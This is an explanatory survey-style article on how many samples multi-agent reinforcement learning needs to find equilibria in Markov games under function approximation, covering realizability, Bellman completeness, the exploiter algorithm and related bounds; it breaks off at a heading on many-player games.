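# How many samples multi-agent reinforcement learning needs to find an equilibrium when functions are approximated

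## Markov games, equilibria and what is counted as a sample

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions in an environment and observing the rewards that follow. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and each agent's rewards depend on what all of them do. Examples include poker, Go, real-time strategy games and teams of robots. There is usually no single best policy for an agent, because the best way to act depends on how the others act. The usual aim is therefore an equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

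The learning algorithm does not know the rules of the environment at the start and must learn from data. Sample complexity is the smallest amount of data an algorithm needs to find, with high probability, an equilibrium to within error ε. Theorists know this number fairly well when the environment is small enough to list every state in a table. Most environments of interest are far larger, so the algorithm needs function approximation, which means fitting a function, such as a linear function or a neural network, to predict values in states it has never visited. The amount of data needed then depends on the set of functions, the kind of equilibrium, the number of players and how the algorithm may collect data.

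### The game and its policies

The standard model is the Markov game, or stochastic game. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the episodic form, which has m players, S states, Aᵢ actions for player i, and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. Every episode starts in a state s₁. At step h, all players see the state sₕ and choose actions simultaneously, forming the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₘ). Player i receives a reward rᵢ,ₕ(sₕ, a) between 0 and 1, and the environment draws the next state from the transition distribution Pₕ(· | sₕ, a). The players' rewards can be related in any way, so the model includes pure cooperation and pure conflict. With two players and r₂ = −r₁, the game is zero-sum. With one player, it is a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of single-agent reinforcement learning.

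A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened in the episode. Under a product policy, written π = π₁ × … × πₘ, each player randomizes independently. Under a correlated policy, the players share a random signal that can coordinate their actions, as a traffic light does for drivers. Jin and colleagues let this signal persist through the whole episode, so picking one of a thousand policies at random and having everyone follow it to the end counts as a joint policy, though not a Markov one. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* that non-Markov policies are what several of the early algorithms return when the number of samples they need does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

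The value of a joint policy π to player i, from state s at step h, is the expected sum of the remaining rewards:

Vᵢ,ₕ(s; π) = E[ rᵢ,ₕ(sₕ, aₕ) + … + rᵢ,H(s_H, a_H) | sₕ = s, all follow π ].

The Q-function Qᵢ,ₕ(s, a; π) is the value Vᵢ,ₕ(s; π) with the joint action at step h fixed to a. Below, Vᵢ(π) denotes the value from the start, Vᵢ,₁(s₁; π), and π₋ᵢ denotes the joint policy of all players except i. A best response of player i is a policy π′ᵢ, independent of the others' randomness, that maximizes Vᵢ(π′ᵢ × π₋ᵢ). If the other players' policy is fixed and Markov, finding a best response is a single-agent problem, because player i can treat the others as part of the environment.

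### Three equilibria and their gaps

The equilibrium gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. For a Nash equilibrium (NE), π must be a product policy, and the gap is

gap(π) = maxᵢ [ max over π′ᵢ of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ × π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ].

The coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) has the same formula but lets π be correlated. The correlated equilibrium (CE) allows more deviations. A strategy modification φᵢ takes the history and the action recommended to player i, and returns the action that the player takes instead. Writing φᵢ ∘ π for the joint policy after this change, the gap is

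gap(π) = maxᵢ [ max over φᵢ of Vᵢ(φᵢ ∘ π) − Vᵢ(π) ].

A modification may ignore the recommendation, in which case it is an ordinary deviation. The CE condition therefore covers every deviation that the CCE condition covers, as well as modifications that use the recommendation. Every NE is a CE, and every CE is a CCE.

A game with one state and one step shows that both inclusions are strict. The payoffs come from an example by Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial that Modica (2024) works through in *Notes on Correlated Equilibrium*. The row player's payoff is listed first.

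| | Left (L) | Centre (C) | Right (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top (T)** | 0, 0 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
| **Middle (M)** | 2, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom (B)** | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium both players choose uniformly at random and earn 2 on average. Suppose instead that a mediator draws one of the six cells off the diagonal, each with probability 1/6, and tells each player only its own action. A row player who is told T infers that the column player has C or R with equal probability. Obeying then yields 3 on average, switching to M yields 2, and switching to B yields 1. By symmetry, obeying is also best for every other recommendation, so the distribution is a CE with payoff 3 for each player. It is not an NE because no pair of independent choices produces it.

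Next, suppose the mediator draws only from (T, C), (M, R) and (B, L), each with probability 1/3. The row player always earns 4 and the column player always earns 2. A column player who commits in advance to any one column faces each row a third of the time and still earns 2, while a row player who commits to any one row drops from 4 to 2. Neither gains by committing, so the distribution is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a column player told to play C knows that the row is T and would earn 4 by playing R instead. Replacing C by R, R by L and L by C raises the column player's payoff from 2 to 4. The distribution therefore has a CCE gap of 0 and a CE gap of 2.

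The example needs three actions per player, because in two-by-two games the two notions coincide, as Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta note in *Coarse Correlation and Coordination in a Game* (2017). They describe a CCE as a scheme in which each player decides whether to commit to the mediator's draw before seeing any of it. In their laboratory experiment, which used another three-by-three game, the CCE on offer had an average payoff of 10/3, against 3 at the only Nash equilibrium. Subjects declined to commit and played the Nash equilibrium, although they accepted a lottery with the same odds when no other player was involved. Learning theory uses the CCE mainly because linear programming can find one in a known general-sum game, whereas computing a Nash equilibrium of such a game is intractable in general.

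Papers define the gap in slightly different ways, which matters when comparing their theorems. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) adds up the players' gains where others take the largest, which changes the gap by at most a factor equal to the number of players. It also adds "do not deviate" to each player's options in a CCE. Without that option the gap can be negative. In the six-cell distribution above, for example, every fixed action earns 2 and following the mediator earns 3, so the gap would be −1. This addition hardly affects upper bounds but matters for proving lower bounds. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) makes a more substantial change by considering only deviations to policies in a chosen class. A gap of zero then means that no player can gain by switching to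 a policy in that class. A player might still gain from a policy outside it, unless one assumes that the class is rich enough to contain good responses.

### Ways of getting data

An algorithm can get data from an unknown game in four ways. With online access, it plays episodes in which it chooses a joint policy, starts at s₁ and sees only the states that play reaches. A simulator with random access, which most papers call a generative model, returns a next state for any state and joint action the algorithm chooses. Local access, the focus of Fan and colleagues' paper, lies between these two. The algorithm may query any action, but only in states it has already visited, much as a video-game player reloads a saved position. The fourth is a fixed dataset with no further interaction, which Zhang and colleagues model as n independent records (s, a, r, s′) of a state, a joint action, the players'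 rewards and the next state. What an algorithm can learn from these records depends on whether they cover the right behaviour.

The first three can be ordered by strength. A generative model can simulate local access, and local access can simulate the playing of episodes. A lower bound proved for the generative model therefore also holds for episodes, while an upper bound carries over only from episodes to the generative model. In most of this theory, a single algorithm controls all players during learning. Foster and colleagues point out that lower bounds for centralized control also apply to independent learners, which are a special case, but that independent learners may need more samples.

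The unit also varies. Papers on online access usually count episodes, while papers on simulators count transitions. K episodes of length H contain KH transitions. Jin and colleagues give a lower bound of order H³SA/ε² episodes for small games, where A is the largest number of actions of any player. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of order H⁴SA/ε² transitions for a generative model. The second bound has an extra factor of H only because it counts transitions instead of episodes.

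### A good final policy and low regret

Most sample complexity theorems guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy the algorithm returns at the end has an equilibrium gap of at most ε. This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. It does not limit how badly the agents play while learning.

Regret counts those losses. For the maximizing player in a zero-sum game, let V⋆ be the value of the game, meaning what the player can secure at equilibrium, and let μₖ be its policy in episode k. Then

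Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V⋆ − min over ν of V(μₖ, ν) ],

where ν ranges over the opponent's policies. Each term is the amount by which μₖ falls short against its worst opponent.

Low regret implies a good final policy, by an argument that Chen and colleagues give for a single agent. Suppose the expected regret over K episodes is at most C√K. Then a policy drawn at random from the K that the algorithm used has an expected shortfall of at most C/√K. By Markov's inequality, a bound larger by a factor of 1/δ holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting C/√K equal to ε gives K = C²/ε², which explains the familiar 1/ε². For example, a regret of √(SAH³K) becomes SAH³/ε² episodes, up to logarithms. A good final policy does not imply low regret, because an algorithm can use very poor policies while exploring and still end with an excellent one.

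*The Power of Exploiter* (Jin, Liu and Yu, 2021) replaces the random draw with a stopping rule for two-player zero-sum games. Its algorithm keeps an upper estimate of the game's value and a lower estimate of what the current policy earns against a best response. It outputs the policy from the first episode in which the two estimates are nearly equal, and the regret analysis guarantees that such an episode occurs. The regret above differs from regret against whatever opponent is present, because an algorithm can do well against a weak opponent without learning anything close to equilibrium play.

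### Why a table fails and what a function class does

Chen and colleagues' lower bound grows in proportion to the number of states, S, even for an algorithm that can query a simulator at any state. If the states share no known structure, data about one state don't help the algorithm learn about another, so it must sample them all. An image of 100 black-or-white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. A table of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of players.

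A function class F replaces the table with a set of candidates. For two players with actions a and b, *The Power of Exploiter* uses F = F₁ × … × F_H. Each function fₕ in Fₕ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every triple (s, a, b) and is a candidate for the Q-function of step h. In a linear class, the candidates have the form φ(s, a, b)·θ, where φ is a known list of d features and θ is an unknown weight vector. Other work uses a class of models, each a complete candidate game with transitions and rewards.

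The gain comes from choosing among |F| candidates instead of estimating S separate numbers. Take one fixed function f and a loss between 0 and 1 that measures its fit. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss over n independent samples differs from its true mean by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The algorithm needs this accuracy for all candidates at once, so the failure probabilities add up to at most 2|F|·exp(−2nε²). This is below δ as soon as

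n ≥ log(2|F|/δ) / (2ε²).

Because the tail bound is exponential, the number of samples depends on the logarithm of the class size, and it does not depend on S. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 875 samples for a million candidates and about 1,570 for a trillion. A network with p weights of 16 bits each can represent at most 2^(16p) functions, so its log|F| is at most about 11p, and the number of samples grows with the number of weights.

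For an infinite class F, the logarithm of the size of an ε-covering takes the place of log|F|. An ε-covering is a finite subset of F that contains, for every function in F, a function within ε of it everywhere. For d linear features, this logarithm is roughly d·log(1/ε).

### Realizability and Bellman completeness

The calculation above belongs to ordinary supervised learning, where someone supplies the right answers. In a game the right answer at step h depends on values at step h + 1, which the algorithm must also learn. The Bellman operator describes this dependence. For a fixed joint policy π and player i it takes a guess f about the next step back to the current one:

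(Tᵢ,ₕ^π f)(s, a) = rᵢ,ₕ(s, a) + E[ fₕ₊₁(s′, a′) ], with s′ drawn from Pₕ(· | s, a) and a′ from π at s′.

For Nash equilibria of zero-sum games, the average over π gives way to the solution of a small matrix game at the next state:

(Tₕ f)(s, a, b) = rₕ(s, a, b) + E[ max over μ min over ν of fₕ₊₁(s′, μ, ν) ].

Here μ and ν are probability distributions over the two players' actions, and fₕ₊₁(s′, μ, ν) is the average of fₕ₊₁ under them. The Q-function of the Nash equilibrium, Q⋆, satisfies Q⋆ₕ = TₕQ⋆ at every step.

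Realizability is the assumption that a value class F contains Q⋆, or that a model class contains the true game. The assumption is somewhat stronger in games than in single-agent problems. *The Power of Exploiter* also requires F to contain the value function, against a best response, of every policy the algorithm might derive from a member of F.

Bellman completeness is the assumption that Tₕfₕ₊₁ lies in the class for every f in F. A common generalization lets the result fall in a second, larger class G. Completeness applies to wrong functions as well as true ones, so if F contains a wrong function for step 5, it must also contain the step-4 function that this one implies. Adding functions to F preserves realizability in the basic sense, because Q⋆ stays in F, but it can break completeness, because each new function has an image under T that the class must also contain. The stronger realizability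 that *The Power of Exploiter* requires can fail in the same way, since a new function also brings a new policy, whose value function against a best response must then be in F.

Algorithms need such a demanding assumption because of how they test a candidate function f. The natural test squares the difference between fₕ(s, a, b) and a target, which is the observed reward plus the value f predicts at the next state. The expected result is the squared Bellman error, (fₕ − Tₕf)², plus the variance of the predicted next value. This variance depends on f, so a wrong function whose predicted next values vary little can have a lower loss than the right one. *The Power of Exploiter*, like its single-agent forerunner, corrects for this by subtracting the smallest loss that any g in G achieves on the same targets. When G contains Tₕf, that smallest loss is close to the variance, so subtracting it leaves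 approximately the squared Bellman error. Otherwise, the correction is biased.

Both assumptions are still in use. The single-agent paper *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) relied on both, and so does *Eluder dimension* (2026), which sharpens the regret analysis of the same family of algorithms. Foster and Rakhlin show in the current version of their monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, first issued in 2023, that realizability alone is not enough for sample-efficient reinforcement learning. If the two conditions hold only approximately, with errors ε_real and ε_comp, the guarantee in *The Power of Exploiter* worsens by a term of order H√d·(ε_real + ε_comp), where d is a complexity measure of the function class. More data does not remove this term.

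### Reading a bound such as d·log|F|/ε²

That paper's main result has the typical form. Under realizability and completeness,

K ≈ H²·d·log(|F||G|)/ε²

episodes suffice for an ε-approximate Nash policy, up to constants and logarithms. The bound follows from a regret of order H√(dK·log(|F||G|)) by the division by K described above. Halving ε quadruples the data. The factor log(|F||G|) is the price of choosing among candidates. The factor d is the Bellman-Eluder dimension, which measures how often a function that fits all past data can still be badly wrong on newly visited states and actions. Supervised learning has no such factor, because there the test data resemble the training data. Here each new policy can lead somewhere new.

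With H = 10, d = 20, log(|F||G|) = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 20 million episodes, whether the game has a thousand states or 10³⁰. This figure does not predict how many episodes a real system would need, because the formula omits constants and the bound covers the worst game that meets the assumptions. The bound also leaves out computing time, and according to the paper, the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

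Sample bounds also depend on the scale of rewards. *The Power of Exploiter* assumes that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, the same relative accuracy corresponds to an error H times larger, so a factor of H² in the bound becomes H⁴ for the same ε.

For a linear class with d features, the Bellman-Eluder dimension and the log covering number are both about d, so the bound scales as H²d²/ε². For a plain table, both grow with the number of entries and the bound becomes quadratic in S, although Jin and colleagues cite algorithms for small zero-sum games that need a number of samples only linear in S. The general theorem is useful only when the class has structure that keeps d small. If the class is defined on joint actions, d or log|F| can itself grow exponentially with the number of players.

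## Two players with opposed interests and one joint function class

With two players, a function of the joint action has only A·B entries per state, where A and B are the players' numbers of actions, so exponential growth in the number of players is not yet a problem. The difficulty is exploration. A single agent can explore by optimism, which means following the policy that could have the highest return given the data so far. The policy either earns that return or produces data that correct the estimate. In a zero-sum game, a high value helps one player and hurts the other, so a learner that controls both must decide which player's optimism to follow.

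Early work did not address how many samples are needed. Minimax-Q, which Littman introduced in 1994, extends tabular Q-learning to zero-sum games. *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2013, first presented in 2002), by Lagoudakis and Parr, considered replacing the table with a parameterized function and described the resulting guarantees of stability and performance as "essentially none". Most later theory assumed a simulator or data from a policy that already explored well. Guarantees for methods that use function approximation and learn by interacting with the game date from 2020.

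### Linear functions and a CCE at every step

*Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies linear Markov games. Each triple (s, a, b) has a known vector φ(s, a, b) of d features, and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in φ. The expected value of the next state is therefore linear in φ for any value function, so the Q-function of every pair of policies is also linear in φ.

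Before each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. It fits two weight vectors to past data by regularized least squares, one for an upper estimate Q⁺ and one for a lower estimate Q⁻. It adds a bonus to Q⁺ and subtracts the same bonus from Q⁻. The bonus is β·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over past visits, so the bonus is large where φ points in a direction with little data.

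These estimates are turned into actions by computing a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of a general-sum game at each state s, in which the max player maximizes Q⁺(s, ·, ·) and the min player minimizes Q⁻(s, ·, ·). A CCE is sufficient here and can be computed efficiently, whereas a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game generally cannot. The two players' actions must be chosen jointly because, if the max player solved the matrix game Q⁺(s, ·, ·) and the min player separately solved Q⁻(s, ·, ·), the value of Q⁺ at the resulting pair of actions could lie below the true value.

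To see why, let σ be the CCE at state s, and let V⁺ and V⁻ be the averages of Q⁺ and Q⁻ under σ. By the CCE condition, V⁺ is at least what the max player could get, according to Q⁺, from any fixed action against the min player's part of σ. Since Q⁺ overestimates, V⁺ is at least the true value of the max player's best response. Similarly, V⁻ is at most what the max player's part of σ gets against the min player's best response. If each player follows its own part of σ independently, their possible gains from deviating therefore sum to at most V⁺ − V⁻. The learner plays σ itself, so it collects data at the actions that determine this difference.

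A small change in payoffs can greatly change the value of a CCE. Xie and colleagues give two games whose payoffs differ by at most ε but whose CCE values differ by 1 + ε. Because of this instability, the usual argument fails, which bounds the estimation error on a finite grid of functions and then extends the bound to the functions in between. Their algorithm therefore rounds Q⁺ and Q⁻ to a grid before computing the CCE. A CCE of the rounded game is still a 2ε-approximate CCE of the original.

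When rewards are between −1 and 1 at each step, the algorithm finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium from about d³H⁵/ε² transitions, or d³H⁴/ε² episodes. Its running time is polynomial in d, H, the number of actions and the number of episodes. Xie and colleagues call this setting "offline" because the learner controls both players, although it collects all its data by playing.

### Where the approach meets its limits

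For a general class F, the candidate functions consistent with the data form a confidence set C. To repeat the argument above, the learner needs an upper function f⁺ and a lower function f⁻ in C, and policies μ and ν. The value f⁺(μ, ν) must be at least what any policy could earn against ν under any candidate in C, and f⁻ must meet the mirror-image condition. In a tabular game, the pointwise maximum of all candidates can serve as f⁺ because it stays in the class. *The Power of Exploiter* calls this property optimistic closure and uses rock-paper-scissors to show what can happen without it.

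In the example, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Besides the true payoffs, C contains six candidates that each change one entry. Three raise one of the row player's wins to 1.1, and three lower one of its losses to −1.1. Suppose the row player mixes two actions that are equally good against ν under f⁺. Since f⁺ raises the payoff of at most one of them, some other candidate raises the payoff of the remaining action and gives the row player a higher value, which violates the condition on f⁺. (The paper separately rules out the case in which the raised entry has probability zero.) So the row player cannot mix, and by symmetry neither can the column player. But in rock-paper-scissors no two unmixed actions are best responses to each other, so no solution exists.

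The example rules out only independent policies, so it does not show that correlated play must fail. Drawing (rock, scissors), (scissors, rock) and (paper, paper) with probability 1/3 each satisfies both conditions, with an upper value of 1/30 and a lower value of −1/30. *Towards General Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a broader obstacle to CCE planning. With a general function class, the learner can guarantee optimism at the initial state, but only along the trajectories that its own policies produce. A best response may leave those trajectories and reach states where the estimates have no support in the data, and the regret of a learner that plans by CCE can then diverge.

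### The exploiter algorithm

The Power of Exploiter instead treats the two players asymmetrically. Its algorithm learns a policy for the max player and uses the min player as a training opponent, an idea adapted from AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

Two values derived from a candidate f are needed. The first, V_f, is the value at s₁ when both players solve f's matrix games, and μ_f is the max player's policy in that solution. The other, V_f^μ, is the value at s₁ under f when the max player follows a given policy μ and the min player responds to it as well as f allows. The algorithm starts with C = F and repeats these steps in each episode k:

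1. Choose the function f in C with the highest V_f. Call this value V⁺ₖ and let μₖ = μ_f. This is the optimistic main player.
2. From the same data, build another confidence set, for the value of μₖ against a best response. Choose the function f̃ in it with the lowest V_f̃^μₖ. Call this value V⁻ₖ and let νₖ be the best response to μₖ under f̃. This is the exploiter.
3. If V⁺ₖ − V⁻ₖ is below a threshold of order ε, stop and return μₖ.
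4. Otherwise play one episode with (μₖ, νₖ) and store its transitions.
5. Keep in C only the functions f that satisfy, at every step h, L(fₕ, fₕ₊₁) ≤ min over g in Gₕ of L(g, fₕ₊₁) + β.

Here L is the squared loss from the first section, summed over the stored transitions, where g is the fit and fₕ₊₁ supplies the target. The test for the exploiter's set differs only in the target, where the max player's next action comes from μₖ. The slack β, of order log(KH|F||G|/δ), stops the algorithm from discarding the true function just because another one fits the noise slightly better.

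The choice of opponent in step 2 makes the data useful. Suppose μₖ loses badly after an unusual opening by the min player, but that opening wrongly appears harmless under the optimistic f. An opponent that follows f has no reason to play it, so the error can persist. The exploiter evaluates the opening by the lowest value consistent with the data, and therefore plays it.

The algorithm returns a policy for the max player only. Running it again with the roles swapped gives a policy for the min player, and the two policies together form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

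### From the confidence set to the gap

The proof that this works has a statistical part and a counting part. In the statistical part, a concentration inequality and a union bound over the candidates show that two things hold with high probability in every episode. First, the true functions survive: Q⋆ stays in C, and the true Q-function of μₖ against a best response stays in the exploiter's set. This gives V⁺ₖ ≥ V⋆, and V⁻ₖ is at most the value of μₖ against its worst opponent. Thus V⁺ₖ − V⁻ₖ bounds how far μₖ falls short. Second, every surviving function has a small Bellman error on past data:

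Σ over i < k of E[ (fₕ − Tₕfₕ₊₁)² under (μᵢ, νᵢ) ] ≤ constant · β.

The functions in the exploiter's set satisfy the same inequality with a different operator, Tₕ^μ, which fixes the max player's policy and minimizes only over the opponent's:

(Tₕ^μ f)(s, a, b) = rₕ(s, a, b) + E[ min over ν of fₕ₊₁(s′, μ, ν) ].

Next, the proof splits the difference at the value the two policies really earn together:

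V⁺ₖ − V⁻ₖ = [ V⁺ₖ − V(μₖ, νₖ) ] + [ V(μₖ, νₖ) − V⁻ₖ ].

Each bracket is at most a sum over h of expected Bellman errors under (μₖ, νₖ), the pair that plays the episode. If the difference is large, at least one of the two chosen functions must have large Bellman errors on the states about to be visited. Adding the episode to the dataset makes it harder for functions chosen later to have similar errors.

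The counting part asks how many such surprises are possible, and the Bellman-Eluder dimension supplies the answer. Take a class of functions g and a sequence of probability distributions over (s, a, b). A new distribution ρ is ε-independent of its predecessors ρ₁, …, ρₙ if some g in the class satisfies

√( Σᵢ (E_ρᵢ[g])² ) ≤ ε but |E_ρ[g]| > ε.

In other words, g looks negligible on everything seen so far but is noticeable on ρ. The distributional Eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of distributions in which each is independent of those before it, with the same level ε′ ≥ ε used throughout. *Decentralized Optimistic Hyperpolicy Mirror Descent* (2022) describes it as the longest sequence of independent distributions that the class can tell apart. The original Eluder dimension is the special case in which each distribution is concentrated on a single point.

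For the multi-agent Bellman-Eluder dimension, the functions g are the Bellman errors fₕ − Tₕ^μ fₕ₊₁, for every f in F and every policy μ that a member of F induces. The distributions are either point masses or those that the algorithm's policies can generate. The dimension is the largest value over all steps h, using whichever family of distributions gives the smaller result.

If the dimension is d, a pigeonhole argument bounds the sum of the Bellman errors at one step over K episodes by roughly √(dβK). Adding up the H steps gives

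Σₖ (V⁺ₖ − V⁻ₖ) ≲ H·√(dβK).

The smallest of the K differences is at most their average, H·√(dβ/K). This average falls below ε once K is of order H²dβ/ε². Substituting the value of β gives the bound H²·d·log(|F||G|)/ε² from the introduction.

For a complete linear class, the dimension is about the number of features, because a linear error that is zero along some directions can be nonzero only outside their span. *The Power of Exploiter* also covers games with very many observed states that fall into m unknown groups, where states in the same group behave identically. In these games a variant of the dimension is about m, but the algorithm must take random actions at the step it is learning about, which multiplies the number of samples by A·B.

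For linear games with a total reward of at most 1, Xie and colleagues' bound becomes H²d³/ε² episodes. The exploiter algorithm's bound is H²d²/ε², which is smaller by a factor of d. Its assumptions are also weaker, since the class must be complete but the transitions need not be linear. Unlike Xie and colleagues' algorithm, however, it is not known to run in polynomial time, because nobody has an efficient general method for finding the most optimistic function in C.

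The argument relies on the game being zero-sum. In such a game, all Nash equilibria share one value V⋆, and an opponent that tries to win also exposes the main player's weaknesses. *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games* (2022) mentions technical difficulties that prevented an extension to many players with general-sum rewards and nonlinear functions.

### Value classes and model classes

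Huang and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time. Their minimax Eluder dimension is the distributional Eluder dimension of the errors fₕ − Tₕfₕ₊₁ on single points, where T is the minimax operator. Their algorithm's guarantee depends on this dimension when the learner controls one player and faces an arbitrary opponent, a setting covered in a later section. When the learner controls both players, the guarantee depends on a variant of this dimension, because the algorithm also has to evaluate fixed policies of one player.

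That two-player algorithm keeps a set of pairs (π, f), each with a policy π from a chosen class Π and a Q-function f. It picks the pair with the highest value and then, for the same π, the function with the lowest value. Its regret is of order H·√(dK·log(N_F·N_Π)), where N_F and N_Π are the covering numbers of the two classes. If Π contains only the policies that F induces, the guarantee is comparable to the exploiter algorithm's. The assumptions are also similar. F must contain the value of every π in Π against a best response and be closed under the operator T^π for every such π.

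The same paper also gives an algorithm that uses a class M of models. The class must contain the true model but need not satisfy completeness. Instead, the learner receives a class of test functions that compare a model's predicted rewards and next states with the observed ones. These tests must be able to detect any error that would distort the values. The witness rank W is roughly the number of different kinds of error the tests can detect across all the policies derived from the models. The algorithm needs about H³W²A/(κ²ε²) episodes, times logarithms of the class sizes, where κ ≤ 1 measures how sensitive the tests are to errors that affect values.

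Qiu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL*, also use a class of models but replace the search for an optimistic candidate with a random draw. They start from a prior p⁰ over the models. In each episode they draw a model f for the main player with probability proportional to

p⁰(f) · exp( γ·V_f + ½·Σ log P_f(s′ | s, a, b) ),

where the sum runs over the transitions observed so far. The sum favours models that predicted the data well, and the term γ·V_f tilts the draw towards optimism. The main player adopts its Nash policy in the sampled model. For the exploiter, a separate draw replaces γ·V_f with the negative of the main player's worst-case value, so models in which the main player does badly become more likely.

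This method does not need completeness, because the likelihood of an observed transition does not involve an estimate of the next state's value. The exploiter algorithm needs the correction by G because it uses such an estimate.

The complexity measure here is the generalized Eluder coefficient d_GEC, the smallest constant for which errors on new episodes stay below a bound set by errors on past ones. For a finite class with a uniform prior, the expected regret over K episodes is of order √(d_GEC·H·K·log|F|). Qiu and colleagues show that d_GEC is about H³d for linear games and for linear mixture games, whose transition probabilities are an unknown weighted combination of d known functions. With the total reward rescaled to 1, the sample complexity is about H²·d·log|F|/ε², the same form as the exploiter bound. Qiu and colleagues also cover some games with hidden states, provided the observations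 reveal enough about those states. The coefficient then grows with the cube of the number of possible observations.

Using a model class can increase the number of samples needed by making log|F| larger, because a model has to describe the whole distribution of next states, while a Q-function only has to predict returns. The difference is small for linear mixture games, where d weights determine the model. In a linear game with unknown transition measures, the size of the model class can depend on the number of states, while the size of a class of linear Q-functions does not.

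Posterior sampling also works with value functions. Xiong, Zhong and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √K for such a method in *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022), but they need completeness and warn that the sampling step may be computationally inefficient. Qiu and colleagues suggest approximating posterior sampling with ensembles of models or noisy gradient descent. Their theorems bound the regret but not the running time. The learner must also compute a Nash equilibrium of the sampled model in every episode, so the method in effect assumes an equilibrium oracle.

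| Algorithm | Assumption on the class | Complexity measure | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Linear rewards and transitions | Number of features | Polynomial |
| *The Power of Exploiter* | Realizable and complete Q-functions | Bellman-Eluder dimension | No efficient method in general |
| Huang and colleagues, values | Realizable and complete for every policy in Π | Variant of minimax Eluder dimension | No efficient method in general |
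| Huang and colleagues, models | True model in the class, sufficiently rich tests | Witness rank | No efficient method in general |
| Qiu and colleagues | True model in the class | Generalized Eluder coefficient | Heuristic approximations |

These rates date from 2020 to 2023 and may not be the best now known. Research in 2026 still builds on the same tools. For example, *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses an Eluder-type dimension for games with hidden states and an opponent that reacts to the learner. The decision-estimation coefficient, covered in a later section, is a different approach that also gives lower bounds.

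### What completeness demands of a minimax

For a single agent, completeness concerns one operator, but the exploiter algorithm needs it for the minimax operator T and also for T^μ, for every policy μ that a member of F induces. Each such operator must send every function in F into G, so G may have to contain |F| + |F|² functions at each step. This increases the bound only modestly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, and log|F|² is only twice log|F|. Choosing G in advance is harder, because the operators depend on transitions that the learner doesn't know. If the learner had a class of models that contained the true one, it could fill G with the results of applying each model's operators to every function in F. Without such a class, the learner has to assume that completeness holds for the game.

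The minimax value of a game can be nonlinear in its parameters even when the payoffs are linear in them. Suppose each player chooses one of two actions, and the max player receives θ₁ if both choose the first, θ₂ if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. For positive θ, the value of this game is θ₁θ₂/(θ₁ + θ₂). This is 1/2 for θ = (1, 1) and 3/4 for θ = (1, 3), but 4/3 for their sum, (2, 4), where a linear function would give 5/4. A linear class at one step can therefore produce nonlinear values at the step before, and if different actions at that earlier step lead to different games of this kind, a few linear features cannot represent those values. The maximum in a one-agent problem causes a similar difficulty.

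Linear Markov games avoid this difficulty because the expected value at the next state is linear in φ, no matter how irregular the values themselves are. Xie and colleagues stress that their assumption is strictly stronger than assuming linear value functions. They think it is probably essential for efficient algorithms, and cite a hardness result by Du and colleagues (2020) for a single agent whose value functions are only nearly linear.

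### When only realizability holds

An MDP is a zero-sum game in which the second player has a single action, so lower bounds for one agent carry over to zero-sum games. Consider an agent that makes H binary choices in a row and receives a reward of 1 for exactly one of the 2^H sequences. Let F contain one Q-function for each possible winning sequence. F then contains the true Q-function, and log|F| is only about 0.7·H. Each episode tests only one sequence, so with H = 30, where log|F| is about 21, the agent needs about 537 million episodes on average to find the reward.

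This class is complete. A Bellman backup of a guess about the winning sequence gives the same guess one step earlier, and the backup at the last step gives the true reward, which is in the class. But the class does not have a low Bellman-Eluder dimension. Every untested sequence can still be a surprise, so the dimension is about 2^H.

Linear classes show how much completeness matters. With completeness, the number of episodes needed grows as the square of the number of features. If we assume only that the optimal Q-function is linear in known features, there is an exponential lower bound, which *The Power of Exploiter* cites from Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020). They proved it for planning, where the learner may query a simulator, so it also applies to learning from episodes.

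Without completeness, learning can stall because the exploiter algorithm's test can accept a wrong function. Suppose f is wrong about step h + 1, and the values it implies for step h are 0.2 and 0.8 in two equally common situations. If Gₕ contains only constants, its best fit is 0.5. If fₕ is also 0.5, f has no excess loss and passes the test, although fₕ is off from the implied value by 0.3 in both situations. More data of the same kind don't remove f from the set. The true Q⋆ also stays in the set, but if f predicts a higher value, the optimistic player keeps choosing f and can repeat the same uninformative policy indefinitely. A later section covers the related problems that arise without completeness when the learner has only a fixed dataset.

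The one-agent lower bound does not settle whether the exploiter algorithm's stronger realizability condition could make completeness unnecessary in games. The bound assumes only that Q⋆ is in the class, whereas the exploiter's condition also covers the value of every induced policy against a best response.

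## Many players: exponential cost and how small games avoid it

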